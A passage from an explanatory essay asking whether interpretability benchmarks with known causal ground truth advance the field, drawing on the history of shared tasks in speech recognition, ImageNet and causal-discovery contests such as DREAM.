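# Do benchmarks with known causal ground truth advance mechanistic interpretability?

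## What is a benchmark with known causal ground truth?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to recover the internal computations by which a neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The people who build a network choose the training procedure but not the steps the finished network follows to add two numbers or complete a sentence, and they mostly do not know what those steps are. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and intermediate value, but a list of several billion numbers does not explain how the network works. The field hopes to find the much shorter algorithm, if one exists, that the network carries out.

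A benchmark with known causal ground truth is a public test of mechanistic interpretability methods. Its makers decide in advance the right answer to a question about what causes what inside a network, and score each method by how much of that answer it recovers. Researchers disagree about whether such tests advance the field, partly because "ground truth" and "advance" each have several meanings.

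### Why a plausible account can be wrong

A network may solve a problem differently from a person, so the natural guess about its method can be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person might add the digits and carry, but the network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which treats numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

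People also find meaning too easily. Researchers often interpret part of a network by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers tried this on BERT, an early language model, annotators gave the same internal direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. People can often find a plausible interpretation even for a direction picked arbitrarily.

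Experiments on a network may not single out one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough that they could enumerate the possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced XOR without error. Then they looked for every consistent way to read the neurons in each sub-network as logic gates. They found an average of 535.8 readings per sub-network, or 45,543 in all, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables would. This search found 159 perfect matches, with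 some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are toy networks, though, and training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates. Perhaps a language model, which has to do many things, allows fewer rival readings. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks rival readings disappear at scale has to show why. They also accept that the rivalry may not matter to a pragmatist, who can use either of two accounts if both work equally well for predicting and controlling the network.

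Everyone involved knew that the network computed XOR, but they had no way to tell how it did so, because knowing the correct outputs didn't help with that.

### The parts of a network and the tests on them

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position. A *node* is one of these components, such as an attention head. An *edge* is a connection through which one node's output becomes part of another's input. A *circuit* is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers say carries out a given behaviour.

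*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard small example of a circuit. Given the sequence A B C A B, a network should continue with C. In a two-layer model, an early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to the position carrying that information and raises C's score as the next token. The circuit has two nodes, which are the heads, and an edge between them.

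Researchers test such a claim by interfering with the network. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution. If ablating the early head stops the network from continuing with C, the head mattered. The removed contribution has to be replaced with something, usually zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices.

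*Activation patching* is a more targeted operation that replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, to see how the output changes. A researcher might run a model on "the capital of Italy is", store what one component computes, and insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries some information about which country the prompt names. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, the test cannot detect what the two prompts share, so it would not find the component that makes the answer a city.

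*Faithfulness* measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. Consider the sentence "When Anna and Paul reached the market, Paul handed a pear to". The right continuation is Anna, and picking it is called indirect object identification (IOI), one of the field's most studied tasks. Let m be the lead, in the network's raw output scores, of Anna over Paul. A common definition is then

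faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full network − m with everything ablated).

If the full network gives Anna a lead of 5, the fully ablated network a lead of 1, and the circuit a lead of 4, faithfulness is 3/4. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full network's lead, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated network.

A *causal variable* is a quantity in a proposed algorithm that a network may represent somewhere inside, such as the carried digit in addition. The representation can be spread across several neurons. Suppose the carry is 1 when two neurons' values add up to 4 and 0 when they add up to 2, however the total is divided between them. Then neither neuron alone is enough to determine the carry. A *featurizer* is a function that re-expresses an internal vector in new coordinates. Here, a suitable featurizer replaces (a,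 b) with (a + b, a − b), which gives the carry its own coordinate. For example, the values (3, 1) become (4, 2). A researcher can then lower the first coordinate from 4 to 2 and convert back to neuron values, which gives (2, 0). This changes the carry from 1 to 0 and leaves the other coordinate at 2.

That featurizer depended on knowing the answer. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a featurizer that researchers train without labels. It learns a large set of features and expresses each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises error in rebuilding the vector, and it also penalises the total amount of feature activity so that most features stay at zero on any one input. The vector for a word in a compliment about a red coat might be a large amount of a "red" feature plus a little of a "praise" feature, with thousands of others at zero. Because the training uses no labels for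 carries, researchers have to find out whether any SAE feature corresponds to the carry.

### One intervention in numbers

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, illustrates the main test for a causal variable with two sums, 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the second input.

The proposed algorithm is the addition method children learn. For 17 + 25, it adds the ones digits to get 7 + 5 = 12, writes down 2, and sets the carry to 1. The tens digits and the carry add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.

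In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher sets a variable to the value it has on a second input, in both the algorithm and the network, and compares the outputs. In the algorithm, the researcher works through 17 + 25 again but forces the carry to 0. The ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32.

The researcher first runs the network on 30 + 47 and records the features that supposedly hold the carry, then runs it on 17 + 25, overwrites those features with the recorded values, lets everything else compute as usual, and reads the answer. If the answer is 32, the network and the algorithm have responded the same way. If it is still 42, overwriting the features made no difference, either because the carry is somewhere else or because the network has another route to the answer. An answer of 64 would suggest that the swap brought over the whole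 second number, since 17 + 47 = 64.

The prediction is informative because the predicted answer is wrong. Any working method of addition, including the Fourier method, gives 42 without intervention, so we cannot distinguish the methods by their correct answers. If changing these particular features makes a network produce this particular mistake, the network probably contains something that behaves like a carry.

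One pair of sums is weak evidence, so researchers test many pairs and report the share on which the two outputs agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. Choosing the pairs at random can inflate this score. Of the hundred possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time. The algorithm predicts no change on those pairs, so a method that had found nothing could still score about 50%. When the outputs agree across well-chosen interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that it is simpler but responds in the same way to matched changes.

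### Where the right answer comes from

Everything in a benchmark depends on where its makers got the answer, and there are three quite different places.

Researchers may know a network's mechanism because they put it there. A *built-in mechanism* is a computation that a network's makers deliberately compiled or trained it to contain. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists several tools, including Tracr, which compiles programs in a small language called RASP into transformers, and InterpBench, a collection of more realistic transformers with known circuits. Every edge in these networks is known to be either inside or outside the circuit, so a method is easy to score. One common score is the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. With two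 edges inside and three outside, there are six such pairs, so a method that orders five of them correctly scores 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. According to the same paper, these collections test whether a method can locate a circuit, but few benchmarks test whether it can explain what the circuit's parts do.

In other benchmarks, the answer is a hypothesis that researchers have proposed. The carry-the-one algorithm, for example, is a hypothesis about ordinary language models, which nobody designed to add that way. The benchmark's makers know exactly how the algorithm responds to an intervention, but not whether the network contains anything like it. A high score is evidence for the hypothesis and the method together, but a low score is ambiguous because the method may have missed the variable or the variable may not exist. Mueller and colleagues accept that their models may not contain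 a carry variable. Published circuits for ordinary networks are similarly uncertain, and Geng and colleagues use them as reference points without assuming that they must beat rival circuits.

The last option is to use a *proxy score*, such as faithfulness, which researchers can compute without knowing the true mechanism. Proxy scores are attractive because they work on any network, including the large ones that people actually use. But the 85 sub-networks that computed XOR all had perfect scores on a proxy of this kind, so researchers could not use it to choose among them.

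Only a built-in mechanism is ground truth in the full sense, because somebody fixed the correct answer before the methods were run and independently of them. A single benchmark may combine all three, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does, so it helps to know which part a result came from.

### What the dispute is about

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers report carefully selected examples, leave out simple baselines, and judge methods with overlapping uses by incompatible measures. Explanations get more credit for being easy to understand than for being true to the network, which favours the persuasive ones. Shared tasks and a shared score would at least let researchers compare rival methods directly. Mueller and colleagues claim more for their benchmark, writing that it "increases our confidence that there has been real progress in the field", partly because it separates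 methods clearly. But separation alone shows only that the score responds to some difference between methods. The answer key determines whether that difference is in how accurately they describe the network.

Some researchers doubt that interpretability has, or can have, the kind of public score that other branches of machine learning rely on. In image recognition or programming, a score tied to the right answers filters out bad ideas, so people can work fast with weak statistics and still produce something useful. No comparable score measures whether someone has understood a network's internals. On this view, the field has already suffered from acting as if one did, with several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attracting great enthusiasm until follow-up work found that much of the insight was noise or held only in favourable cases. A similar problem appeared in neuroscience, when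 a study applied the field's standard tools to a fully documented microprocessor and got plausible stories that missed how it worked. These researchers conclude that interpretability should stop borrowing the habits of fields with leaderboards, and that its researchers should ask of each result how they might be fooling themselves and what experiment would expose it.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks. The sceptical argument is strong against proxy scores but weaker against compiled networks, where methods can plainly be scored against a known answer. The sceptics themselves think such tests are worth building. They object that these networks may be unlike the ones anyone wants to understand, so a researcher whose method scores well must still take the usual scientific care.

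How much this matters depends on what "advance" means. It could mean that researchers discard bad methods. This is a fairly low bar for a benchmark, since if a method cannot find a mechanism deliberately built into a small network, researchers have reason to doubt it on a large one until someone explains the failure. It could mean that researchers find better methods, which is harder because higher scores must keep corresponding to better methods while many people are trying to raise them. Or it could mean that findings about ordinary networks become more reliable, so that a report that a language model adds by carrying, for example, is more likely to be true than before. A benchmark could weed out weak methods and encourage strong ones for years without achieving this, if ordinary networks compute differently from the test networks.

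## Why did shared tasks speed up other fields of machine learning?

Hopes that shared tasks will advance mechanistic interpretability rest largely on what happened in speech recognition and image classification. In both fields, many research groups worked on the same public problem with common data and one scoring rule, and their systems improved greatly. Whether interpretability can repeat this depends on how much of the improvement came from the shared tasks, and on what those tasks needed to work.

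### Speech recognition

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, wrote to an acoustics journal that speech recognition researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures. Pierce had already chaired the committee that persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, describes the letter's effect as even more devastating than the committee's. Most American companies and universities either left speech recognition or retreated to very small problems, such as recognising single words from a short list.

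Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, kept working on the general problem. His group compared algorithms by training and testing them on the same data and scoring them by computer. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that extended the comparison from algorithms to research groups by giving every site the same data and the same automatic score. Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare the data, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning. One collection, TIMIT, contained about five hours of speech from 630 speakers, who read ten sentences each. Its first version was released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test sets. The tasks of the period were narrow. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) quotes sentences from one about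 naval ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?"

At first Wayne mainly wanted to reassure sceptics that DARPA would not be paying for more of what Pierce had described. Many researchers disliked the constant testing and said it made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But according to the computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Church calls this hill climbing, in which a researcher makes a small change, keeps it if the score goes up, and tries another.

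Liberman thinks the scores let newcomers join without first having to define a problem and collect data for it, and led researchers to share goals and assumptions. Perhaps most important, DARPA could show its funders a steadily improving number, which justified decades of funding before anyone had a product to sell. By 2010 speech recognition and machine translation worked well enough for many uses, which Liberman credits to a very large number of small improvements rather than any major breakthrough.

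### The Common Task Framework

Liberman's obituary calls what Wayne did the "common task method". The statistician David Donoho credits Liberman with the now more common name, Common Task Framework, and lists its three ingredients in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). The first is a public training dataset in which each observation has some measurements and the correct label. The second is a set of enrolled competitors who all try to infer a rule that predicts the label from the measurements. The third is a referee who scores each submitted rule on test data that the competitors cannot see.

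The Netflix Prize followed this plan closely. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by its subscribers and offered $1 million for better predictions of about three million others that it withheld. It used half of the withheld ratings for a public leaderboard and the other half only to decide the winner, so a team would have gained nothing in the end by fitting its system to the quirks of the leaderboard half. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions.

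### ImageNet

The best-known case is the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in recognising what a photograph shows. Its organisers took their categories from a dictionary-like database of English nouns, found candidate pictures with search engines, and paid some 49,000 online workers to check them. The contest used 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. A system made five guesses for each picture and was counted right if one of them matched the official label.

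The best error rate on this measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Deep neural networks dominated the contest afterwards, and then much of machine learning.

A falling error rate on one set of pictures could mean that systems were getting better at recognising things in general, or only in those pictures. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in 2019 by building a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and running the old systems on it. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14%, equal to roughly five years of progress, so an ImageNet score isn't a reliable measure of how often a system recognises photographs in general. The order of the systems, however, hardly changed. The drop also didn't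 look like the result of overfitting, in which researchers gradually adapt their systems to accidents of the test, because the newest systems had had the most opportunity for that and lost the least accuracy. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in the pictures collected.

Salaudeen and Hardt went further in *ImageNot* (2024), building a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while matching only its size and number of categories. They took pictures from a noisy web crawl and chose them only by how well their captions matched the category, whereas ImageNet's organisers had people check the pictures. They then trained six important ImageNet-era model designs on the new dataset from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessor by about as much.

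ImageNet rankings have limits. When experts relabelled ImageNet pictures and allowed several labels for each, the gaps between systems shrank. Among the most accurate recent models, rank on ImageNet no longer predicts rank on some specialised tasks, such as telling individual beluga whales apart. Still, a researcher in 2014 who chose a design because it led on ImageNet probably chose one that also worked well on other kinds of photograph.

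### Did the shared task cause the progress?

Both histories compare a field before and after it adopted shared tasks, but much else changed in between. Wayne's programme brought money back to a field that had lost it. It also spread a statistical approach that Jelinek's group had been using for over a decade, which might have won without any contest. ImageNet was a very large set of labelled pictures as well as a contest, and deep networks need both large datasets and fast computers.

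The Netflix Prize is cleaner evidence. Matrix factorisation, the method that became famous there, describes each film and each viewer by a few numbers and predicts a rating from how well they match. Researchers had proposed it for search in 1990 and for film recommendation in 1998, but it wasn't clear that it beat the older approach of looking for similar viewers or films. The leaderboard showed everybody that it did. Similarly, researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques, because they raised ImageNet scores. In these cases the idea already existed or would have existed anyway, and the shared task gave people quick, credible evidence that it was good.

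Other cases suggest that a shared task achieves little by itself. Bill Highleyman set out many of the framework's principles in a 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers. Yet benchmarks then fell out of use throughout the 1970s, according to Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The contest to predict the shapes of proteins began in 1994, but the neural network that far outperformed all earlier methods came more than 25 years later.

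The Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017, had nearly everything on Donoho's list. Its organisers gave entrants 15 years of survey data on more than 4,200 families and asked them to predict how the children were doing at 15. *Statistical modeling* (2020) reports 160 valid submissions, ranging from ordinary statistics to machine learning. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best entry scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. Perhaps the survey left out what mattered, or perhaps such outcomes are mostly unpredictable, but in either case entrants could not make up for information that the data lacked.

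Money and data are also partly results of shared tasks. According to Liberman, the scores kept the money coming, and organisers of a shared task have to publish data. Donoho's later essay, *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), credits the recent pace of research to the combination of sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and setting challenge problems. With all three, a researcher can download the leading program, change one part and find out the same day whether the change helped. Without the code, they would first have to rebuild the program from a written description.

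Shared tasks probably help most in fields that already have many half-tested ideas, adequate data and enough computing power. In those fields, easy and trusted comparisons let the good ideas spread much faster. If a field lacks any of the three, the comparisons help little. Hardt, who mostly admires benchmarks, calls their success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". A field that introduces a shared task today can't count on the same result.

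### Overfitting to the test

Statistics textbooks tell researchers to set test data aside and use it only once, but machine learning researchers test on the same data thousands of times. This could produce misleading scores even if nobody ever sees the answers. For example, someone could fill in hundreds of answer sheets at random for a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, submit them, keep those that score above 50%, and make a final sheet by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final sheet can score well above 50% on this test, even though the person who made it knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on new questions.

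This kind of failure seems to be rare. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a competition platform that keeps a second test set for the final ranking, as Netflix did. It found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed one explanation in 2015, based on an algorithm they called the Ladder, which reports a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin. If the best score is 80% and the margin is half a point, entries that score 60% and 80.3% both get the reply "80%", and an entry must reach 80.5% to get a new number. The person with the random answer sheets then learns almost nothing, because nearly every sheet gets the same reply. Blum and Hardt proved that under this rule the leaderboard keeps an accurate record of the best score. They suggested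 that researchers behave rather as if the rule applied, since they publish clear improvements and mostly respond to other people's clear improvements. Another explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand models amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found that tuning on the test set raised scores but mostly preserved rankings when they did it for every design. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight designs per benchmark, they repeatedly tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, and picked the best combination either on separate data, which is the correct practice, or on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised scores by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10,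 a benchmark of small images, and by as much as 2.8 points on one language task. When only one design had this advantage, 18 of the 40 designs overtook a rival that they should have trailed. When every design had it, only two neighbouring pairs changed places, both too close to separate anyway, and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. However, these settings were chosen at random, and people who study each test result before choosing the next setting might distort the results more.

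The Ladder explanation also depends on there being a single ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines benchmarks that score submissions on several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. Many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting, and each one that is reveals a little about the hidden data. If the number of criteria is small and fixed, the test set has to grow only in proportion to log *k* to stay reliable, where *k* is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log *k*, the test set may have to grow in proportion to √*k*. For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000.

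Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real language-model benchmarks with a version of the random-answer trick. Each entry sent every question to one of two language models at random, and the final entry took a majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attackers reached a first place that vanished on held-out data in 49% of trials on average. The figure rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi don't claim that honest researchers do this by accident, and they leave open how often it happens.

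Language models are trained on web data that may include the test questions. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13% on GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems modelled on a popular older set. The paper proposes a sealed exam, in which entrants submit their finished systems before anyone outside the organising group has seen the questions. Hardt would instead give every model the same practice on the task before comparing them, so that no model gains from having prepared more.

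### Choice of task, and secrecy

The choice of a shared task can partly determine which method looks best. In the 1990s a rival technique, the support vector machine, read handwritten digits about as well as neural networks did, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks declined. Researchers were late to recognise that neural networks did better on larger and more varied problems such as ImageNet. The digit task helped steer them away from the better method for perhaps a decade.

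The usual reply is that rankings transfer, as they did from ImageNet to ImageNot. Organisers can also combine many tasks so that no single one decides the ranking, but Hardt warns that combined rankings are less stable than single-task ones. Suppose the overall ranking averages each model's position on two tasks. Model A comes first and model B second on one task, and they swap places on the other, so they tie. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on the first task but lands between B and A on the second. A's average position drops to 2 while B's stays at 1.5, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

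Competition also gives people a reason to keep their methods secret. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks in language processing from 2014 to 2016. About 9% of teams published no description of their system, and Nissim and colleagues worry that some of the published descriptions are vague. Teams also had unequal resources. On a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last, all-company teams averaged 0.23 and teams without a company averaged 0.52. But the company teams published descriptions more often than the others did, so the figures do not show that industry was more secretive. Nissim and colleagues want entrants to report what failed. They also propose a main contest in which entrants may use any code, data or model that they release to everyone afterwards, with a separate contest for those who won't. This would not make a single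 round fair, but every team could start the next round with the winner's code, data and models.

### Six conditions

There is no single account of when a shared task will help a field, so the six conditions below combine claims by Donoho, Liberman, and Freiesleben and Zezulka with inferences from the cases.

1. Someone fixes the answer independently of the methods under test. Donoho's labels come with the data, and Freiesleben and Zezulka require test data that is independent of the models. Extending this from labels to other kinds of answer, such as a mechanism, is an inference. The answers may contain some errors, since Hardt's group has proved that noisy labels need not spoil a ranking. Answers about causes are harder to obtain, and *Statistical modeling* argues that a shared task on causal questions needs extra assumptions.

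2. There is one correct answer, or the scoring rule accepts every correct one. This is an inference, mainly from ImageNet's troubles. About 20% of its pictures have several plausible labels but only one official label. Allowing five guesses was a patch, and under it a system that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Interpretability may find this condition especially hard to meet, given the 45,543 readings of one tiny XOR network.

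3. A computer can calculate the score, and the score rises only as the answer gets closer to the truth. Liberman stresses automatic scoring, and Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that the measure reflect performance at the task. The word "only" is an inference and asks for more than either. Kapoor and Narayanan observe in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) that fields with shared tasks can become single-minded about optimising, and people who are single-minded about a score will find the ways to raise it that have nothing to do with the truth.

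4. The test data stays hidden. This is Donoho's own requirement. Image classification broke it for years without much harm to its rankings, so it seems to matter most when some entrants can see the answers and others cannot.

5. Many groups enter, over repeated rounds. Donoho lists competitors as an ingredient, and Wayne's groups faced a test twice a year. That the numbers and the repetition matter is an inference from Liberman's small improvements, which needed many hands and many years to add up. Contests in interpretability are still young by comparison.

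6. The rankings carry over to new data and to real use. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these as separate steps, from one benchmark to others like it, then to the task in general, then to a decision about which system to use, and each step needs its own evidence. Organisers cannot guarantee this condition when they design the task. Somebody has to go back and check, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet in 2019, two years after the last contest.

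## What happened when the fixed answer was a causal one?

People can label a photograph by looking at it, but they can't tell which of two columns of measurements caused the other that way. Organisers of shared tasks about causes therefore struggle to meet the first of the six conditions, that someone fixes the answer independently of the methods under test. Two fields have tried anyway. *Causal discovery* infers what causes what from data. *Treatment effect estimation* starts from a known treatment, such as a drug or a childcare programme, and estimates how much difference it made and to whom.

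In causal discovery, an experiment would usually show whether X causes Y, by forcing X to change and checking whether Y changes too. But such experiments are often too expensive, unethical or technically impossible, as *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) points out, so people want methods that work from passive observation. Individual treatment effects can't be observed even with an experiment, because each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and a researcher only ever sees one. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect across many patients, but it can't show how a treated patient would have done untreated.

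Benchmark organisers have mostly used simulated data, where they know the causal answer because they wrote the equations. A few have collected real cases in which the answer is common knowledge, or have run experiments on systems where this is practical, such as bacteria.

### Which of two variables is the cause?

The smallest problem in causal discovery is to decide which of two variables causes the other. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 real pairs from 37 datasets in fields including meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. One pair is the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations. Altitude must be the cause, since heating a station does not change its altitude.

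One of the best methods tested looks for additive noise. It fits a curve that predicts Y from X and checks whether the errors are unrelated to X, then does the same in the other direction. If the errors appear unrelated to the input in only one direction, the method picks that direction as the causal one. It was right on 63% of the real pairs, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for random guessing. Close variants scored between 63% and 85% across the real pairs and several sets of simulated ones.

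A rival family of methods had scored around 80% on an earlier version of the collection. On the full 100 pairs it still beat chance, but by less. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the larger collection and their more cautious weighting of similar pairs explain the drop. One of the family's best variants only divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and names the variable with the larger ratio as the cause. This worked fairly well on the real pairs and no better than chance on the simulated ones. With a different setting, methods from the same family ranged from below chance on one simulation to above 90% on another. They seemed to be picking up features of the data that happen to point to the cause in some collections and to the effect in others.

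In 2013 the machine learning researcher Isabelle Guyon turned the problem into a contest on Kaggle. *Discriminant Learning Machines*, by Kalainathan, Goudet and colleagues, describes the design. Entrants received 12,081 labelled pairs of variables for training and had to judge 4,050 others. About 18% of the pairs were real and the rest artificial. In some pairs the variables were unrelated, or related only through a common cause, so entrants could not assume that one variable in every pair caused the other. The organisers also put all the variables on the same scale and gave causes and effects similar numbers of distinct values, so that these differences would not reveal the answer.

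The contest drew 266 teams, and the winner scored 0.82 on an average of two AUROCs, one for each causal direction. Most entrants had switched from reasoning about what a cause should look like to training a standard classifier. They calculated many statistics for each pair, more than 20,000 in the winner's case, and the classifier predicted the label from them.

Afterwards the organisers tested the best entries on 3,648 new pairs from a simulator of gene activity. Without retraining, the winner scored 0.81 and the runner-up 0.87, but the third-placed entry fell to 0.60, not far above chance. When the organisers retrained the three entries on half of the new pairs, all scored above 0.98 on the other half. Kalainathan and colleagues take these results as proof of the winners' merit. The top two entries did succeed on the new data without retraining. But the jump to near-perfect scores after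 retraining on one simulator suggests that a classifier can learn patterns specific to that simulator, which is easier than learning about causes.

Real data can contain such marks too. Someone studying how voltage affects a bulb's brightness will probably set the voltage to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and measure the brightness each time. The voltage column then has a few evenly spaced values, and the brightness column has many irregular ones. A classifier can learn to pick the evenly spaced column as the cause, which works here only because of how people run experiments.

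Later methods of this trained kind reached about 80% on Mooij's real pairs, and *Latent Instrumental Variables as Priors in Causal Inference* (2020) reports 83.2% for a method based on a different idea. These scores are well above 63%, but they are hard to compare. The 100 pairs come from only 37 datasets. If each dataset counts as one independent case, a score of 80% has a standard error of six or seven points, so a lead of three points means little. The pairs and their answers have also been public for years. In a chapter of Guyon, Statnikov and Batu's *Cause Effect Pairs in Machine Learning* (2019), the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt concluded that the winning approaches probably would not extend beyond two variables.

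### Gene networks on a computer

Most scientific questions involve many variables. In a cell, some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and biologists would like a map of which gene regulates which. The DREAM challenges, a yearly series that took its format from the protein-structure contest, asked teams to recover such maps. Nobody knows the complete map for a real organism, so the organisers sometimes gave up realism in order to have a known correct answer (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010, *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*).

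For the third round, DREAM3, the organizers cut 15 small networks out of the known gene maps of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. They wrote equations for how each gene would respond to its regulators, simulated a set of standard laboratory experiments, and added random measurement noise. Teams had to rank all possible edges from most to least likely. Circuit benchmarks use a similar task for interpretability methods, and DREAM3 also scored the rankings by AUROC, together with a measure of how many of the top-ranked edges were real.

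Twenty-nine teams entered. On the networks of 10 genes, 26 of them did no better than chance by the usual statistical standard. On the networks of 100 genes, the same was true of 8 of 22 teams. A team from Yale won at all three network sizes, mainly because it correctly guessed the type of noise the organisers had added.

Prill and colleagues then tried something much simpler. For each pair of genes, they asked how far B moves from its usual level when somebody deletes A:

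z = (B's level without A − B's average level) / B's standard deviation.

If B averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and falls to 2 when A is missing, z is −4. Ranking every edge by the size of z would have come second on the smallest networks, first on the medium-sized ones and tied for first on the largest.

This is partly reassuring, because deleting a gene and seeing what changes is a sensible way to look for its targets. But the formula worked so well partly because deleting a gene in the simulation had large effects on its direct targets and only small ones further along, so the formula rarely confused direct with indirect effects. It was weaker on genes with several regulators that can substitute for one another. Deleting one of those regulators changes little, and even the ten best teams missed many of the edges between such regulators and their targets.

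The organisers also ran a well-respected published algorithm on the data, and it did no better than chance. The algorithm relied on linked genes rising and falling together across many conditions, which almost never happened in the simulation. Such patterns do occur in real cells, so the failure was little evidence of how the algorithm would perform there. Prill and colleagues concluded that DREAM identifies the best teams rather than the best algorithms.

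The following rounds support them. Teams that had done well in DREAM2 did not do well in DREAM3. The Yale method's assumption about noise held for a year, but the method came seventh in DREAM4, where, according to *ENNET*, the noise had a different form. The more general idea of using gene deletions still worked after at least one change of simulator. Pinna, Soranzo and de la Fuente (2010), in *From Knockouts to Networks*, describe the method that won DREAM4's 100-gene task. It also began with standard scores from single-gene deletions, then lowered the rank of edges that a longer route through other genes could explain.

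The problem was still hard when teams could choose the interventions. In another DREAM challenge, teams had a budget of credits for simulated experiments and had to find three missing links in a network. No team found more than one, according to *Network topology and parameter estimation*.

### Sorting by variance

Causal discovery seemed to improve sharply around 2018. Earlier algorithms searched through possible networks piece by piece, which becomes far too slow as the number of variables grows. NOTEARS turned the search into a smooth optimisation problem of the kind machine learning handles well, and a successor, GOLEM, soon followed. On simulated data, both recovered networks very close to the true ones.

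Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) explained why in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows from causes to effects with no loops. The usual simulation draws a random network, gives each arrow a random strength, and calculates every variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Variance, or how widely a variable's values spread, then tends to grow from causes to effects, because each effect combines the variation in its causes with noise of its own.

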